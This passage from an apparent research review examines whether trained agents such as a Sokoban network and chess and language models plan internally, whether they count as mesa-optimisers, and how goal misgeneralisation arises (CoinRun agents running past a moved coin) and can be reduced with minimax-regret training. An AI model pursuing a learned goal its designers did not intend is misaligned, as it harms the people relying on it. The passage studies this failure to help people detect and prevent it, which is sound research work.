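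They then trained decoders to read the model's next ten actions from its activations. Before the model had written any reasoning, the best decoder got the first action right 41.5 per cent of the time and the first five all right 7.3 per cent of the time. Random guessing would get five right about 0.1 per cent of the time, but a decoder could beat that just by learning which sequences are common, because routes often run straight. After the reasoning, accuracy rose to 66.5 per cent for the first action but fell for sequences of five or more. Perhaps the model no longer needs to hold the later steps in its activations once it has written about them.

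A map decoded from the model's activations also helped to explain its errors. On average, about 58 per cent of the moves that were wrong in the real maze would have been right in the decoded one, so some failures may come from misrepresenting the maze rather than from pursuing the goal weakly. Some of that agreement is probably chance, since two of the four directions are often equally good in an open grid. The causal evidence is also weak. Replacing activations changed the model's choices only when it was done in every layer at once, so Arghal and colleagues leave open whether the decoded maps and plans drive the model's actions.

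The table summarises this report's own judgements of the systems in these studies. A grade of "unclear" means the experiments discussed here don't test the ability well enough.

| Ability | Sokoban agent | Chess network | Language models, no written reasoning | Language models, written reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Self-awareness** | Low | Very low | Unclear | Unclear |
| **Planning** | Moderate | Low | Low | Moderate |
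| **Consequentialism** | Low to moderate | Low to moderate | Unclear | Moderate |
| **Scale** | Low | Low | Low | Unclear |
| **Coherence** | Moderate | Low to moderate | Unclear | Moderate |
| **Flexibility** | Moderate | Moderate | Low | Moderate |

Ngo sets no minimum for planning, so all four systems meet the condition to some degree. The Sokoban agent's grade has the best evidence behind it, because researchers have changed the agent's plans and traced how it forms them. But the agent grades moderate for planning and low for scale and self-awareness, so it is still far from the kind of agent that concerns Ngo.

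### Is the Sokoban network a mesa-optimiser?

*Path Channels and Plan Extension Kernels* makes a bolder claim. Taufeeque and colleagues say their network shows that there are agentic mesa-optimisers, which search internally for ways to meet an objective they represent.

Taufeeque and colleagues argue that the network plans internally and that the activations that choose between its routes act as a learned value. This value differs from the training reward because it leaves out the penalty for each step. They consider the difference harmless and call the network a "model organism", a simple case for studying something that might appear in more complex systems. They contrast it with work by Oswald and colleagues (2023), who argued that transformers optimise internally when they fit a line to examples. Fitting a line is also optimisation, but it doesn't involve acting as an agent.

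The argument is weakest on the objective. The network seems to favor short routes because routes race each other, so this bias is built into the dynamics. There is better evidence that the network represents the aim of getting boxes onto targets, since some channels mark the targets and routes grow from those targets. But the rule that routes should start at targets is in the fixed weights, and researchers have found nothing that scores a finished plan.

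The network's estimate of its return does track the training reward, but the final layers produce that estimate after the plan has formed, and it doesn't affect the choice of route. The activations that select the route don't track the reward.

The missing step penalty is also only weak evidence that the network has an objective of its own. Any approximate method for earning reward will depart from that reward in some cases. The network normally finds short routes, and researchers had to set its starting activations to make it choose a longer one. Its choice of the longer route may reflect the limits of a method that usually serves the training reward well, rather than a different aim.

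Another objection is that pruning isn't search. Water poured into a maze of channels also backs up at dead ends and ends up flowing along a route that gets through, but few people would say that it searches. The network differs because it works on a representation of moves it hasn't made yet and can abandon a route before any box moves. This difference seems enough for its pruning to count as search, at least for the route of one box.

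The claim therefore holds only on a loose reading of Hubinger and colleagues' definition, in which an objective can be spread through the weights that guide the search. A strict reading requires a distinct representation that scores the options.

Even on the loose reading, the result gives little evidence of how common mesa-optimisers are among general systems. Taufeeque and colleagues acknowledge that networks with other architectures, such as transformers, or networks trained on other games may learn different algorithms. The Sokoban network cannot have goals beyond its board, whereas Hubinger and colleagues worry about systems that pursue a learned objective in new settings. The result still shows that training on reward can produce an internal planning process that nobody designed.

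### What the label "model-free" leaves open

That demonstration shows that the label "model-free" is a poor guide to what a trained system can do. Researchers have to test the system or examine its internals to find out whether it plans.

An implicit plan can still be harder to use than an explicit one. Chung, Niekum and Krueger (2024), in *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents*, compared how well the inner workings of four Sokoban agents reveal what they will do next:

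- **MuZero**, which searches with a learned model.
- **Thinker**, which also has a learned model but learns for itself how to plan with it.
- **The DRC**, which they classed as an implicit planner.
- **IMPALA**, a network with no memory, which they classed as a non-planner.

For each agent, a separate network learned to predict the agent's next five actions, and a prediction counted as correct only if all five were right. Given the current board and action, the predictor was right about MuZero 40 per cent of the time. When it also received the line of play that MuZero's search had explored most, its accuracy rose to 87 per cent. Thinker's plans improved predictions of its actions by a similar amount. The hidden activations of the DRC and IMPALA gave only moderate improvements.

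The researchers also painted a random empty square blue and tried to predict whether the agent would step on it within five moves. The activations of the DRC and IMPALA didn't help at all, probably because the blue square had no effect on reward and the networks ignored it. The explicit models kept track of the square because they had been trained to predict the whole screen. This gives explicit models an advantage for safety, since people may want to predict events that don't affect the reward.

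The gap between explicit and implicit planners is partly due to how easy their plans are to read. MuZero's plan is an ordered list of actions, while the DRC stores its plan square by square, and a predictor had to learn that format from 50,000 examples. The DRC had also trained for only 25 million steps, compared with two billion for the network that Taufeeque and colleagues studied. The label "non-planner" is based on IMPALA's training and behaviour, but its activations might also contain part of a plan, since Bush and colleagues later reported evidence of planning in a ResNet, a similar kind of network.

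Chung and colleagues also forecast agents' actions without reading their plans, by training a simulator of the game and running the DRC and IMPALA agents inside it for five steps. With an accurate simulator, this predicted the two agents' actions even better than the explicit agents' plans predicted the explicit agents' actions. They then made the simulator less accurate, for example by shrinking it or by randomly cancelling a quarter of the agent's moves in the real game. Forecasts from simulation generally lost more accuracy than forecasts from explicit plans, because an agent in a faulty simulation meets situations it has never seen and behaves oddly.

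### Planning well for the wrong goal

We can know that a system plans, and even what it will do in the next five steps, without knowing what it is trying to achieve. In *AGI safety from first principles*, Ngo separates a system's agency from its goals, and points out that a highly agentic AI whose goal was to remain subordinate to humans might never seek power.

Experiments on goal misgeneralisation show that a system can remain capable in a new situation while appearing to pursue a goal its designers did not intend. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021) trained an agent on CoinRun, a video game in which it dodges obstacles to reach a coin. The coin was worth 10 points, was the only source of points, and always lay at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent still dodged the obstacles skilfully,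 but it generally ran past the coin to the end. The reward had been correct throughout, but in training the agent would have earned the same points whether its goal was to get the coin or to go right.

Other agents made similar mistakes. One was trained to reach a yellow line in a maze. When it later had to choose between a red line and a yellow gem, it chose the gem 89 per cent of the time. Another was rewarded for using keys to open chests in mazes where keys were scarce. In mazes with plenty of keys, it tended to collect them all before opening the remaining chests, although the extra keys were useless.

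An agent's own estimate of future reward may not reveal its goal either. In CoinRun, the part of the network that chose actions had learned to move right, while the part that estimated reward had learned to associate a particular location with high reward.

Langosco and colleagues inferred these goals from behaviour and didn't show that the agents planned, so running to the right could be a habit. Their formal definition of goal misgeneralisation requires only that the agent's path be better explained by the pursuit of some reward than by an arbitrary policy. It therefore doesn't depend on planning, but planning could make it worse, because a planner can find new ways to reach the wrong goal.

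The Sokoban network's method shows how this could happen. Suppose that every target in training had a blue floor. A network might learn to start its routes from blue squares instead of from targets. Its routes would be as long and avoid dead ends as well as before, but on a new board it would skilfully push boxes to any blue square. Researchers would have to find out what starts the routes, because studying how the network extends them wouldn't reveal the error.

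More varied training can reduce the problem. In CoinRun, placing the coin at random in 2 per cent of training levels reduced it greatly. When *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) repeated the experiment with coins spread over the rightmost fifth of the level, the agent learned to find coins anywhere.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts et al., 2025) explains why ordinary training can miss the error. Suppose a mouse earns up to 1 point for finding cheese, which is in the top corner in 99 per cent of the training mazes. A mouse that always goes to the corner loses at most 0.01 points on average, so training that stops within 0.01 of the best possible average score may never correct this behaviour.

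Their remedy is to train against regret, the difference between the best possible score in a maze and the score the agent gets:

G(π; θ) = max_π′ V(π′; θ) − V(π; θ).

Here V is the expected score, π is the agent's policy and θ is the maze. An adversary chooses the mazes where regret is greatest. If the mouse ignores the cheese, the adversary keeps moving the cheese away from the corner, so the mazes where the mouse fails, which would otherwise be rare, make up most of its training. Abdel Sadek and colleagues proved that if the agent can see the whole maze, a policy whose worst-case regret is within ε of the lowest possible will also score within ε of the best possible on any later mixture of the available mazes.

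In practice, the regret-based methods reduced goal misgeneralisation compared with ordinary training, but they didn't always prevent it. The guarantee also requires that developers can generate situations where the two goals call for different behaviour, and that they reward the right behaviour in those situations.
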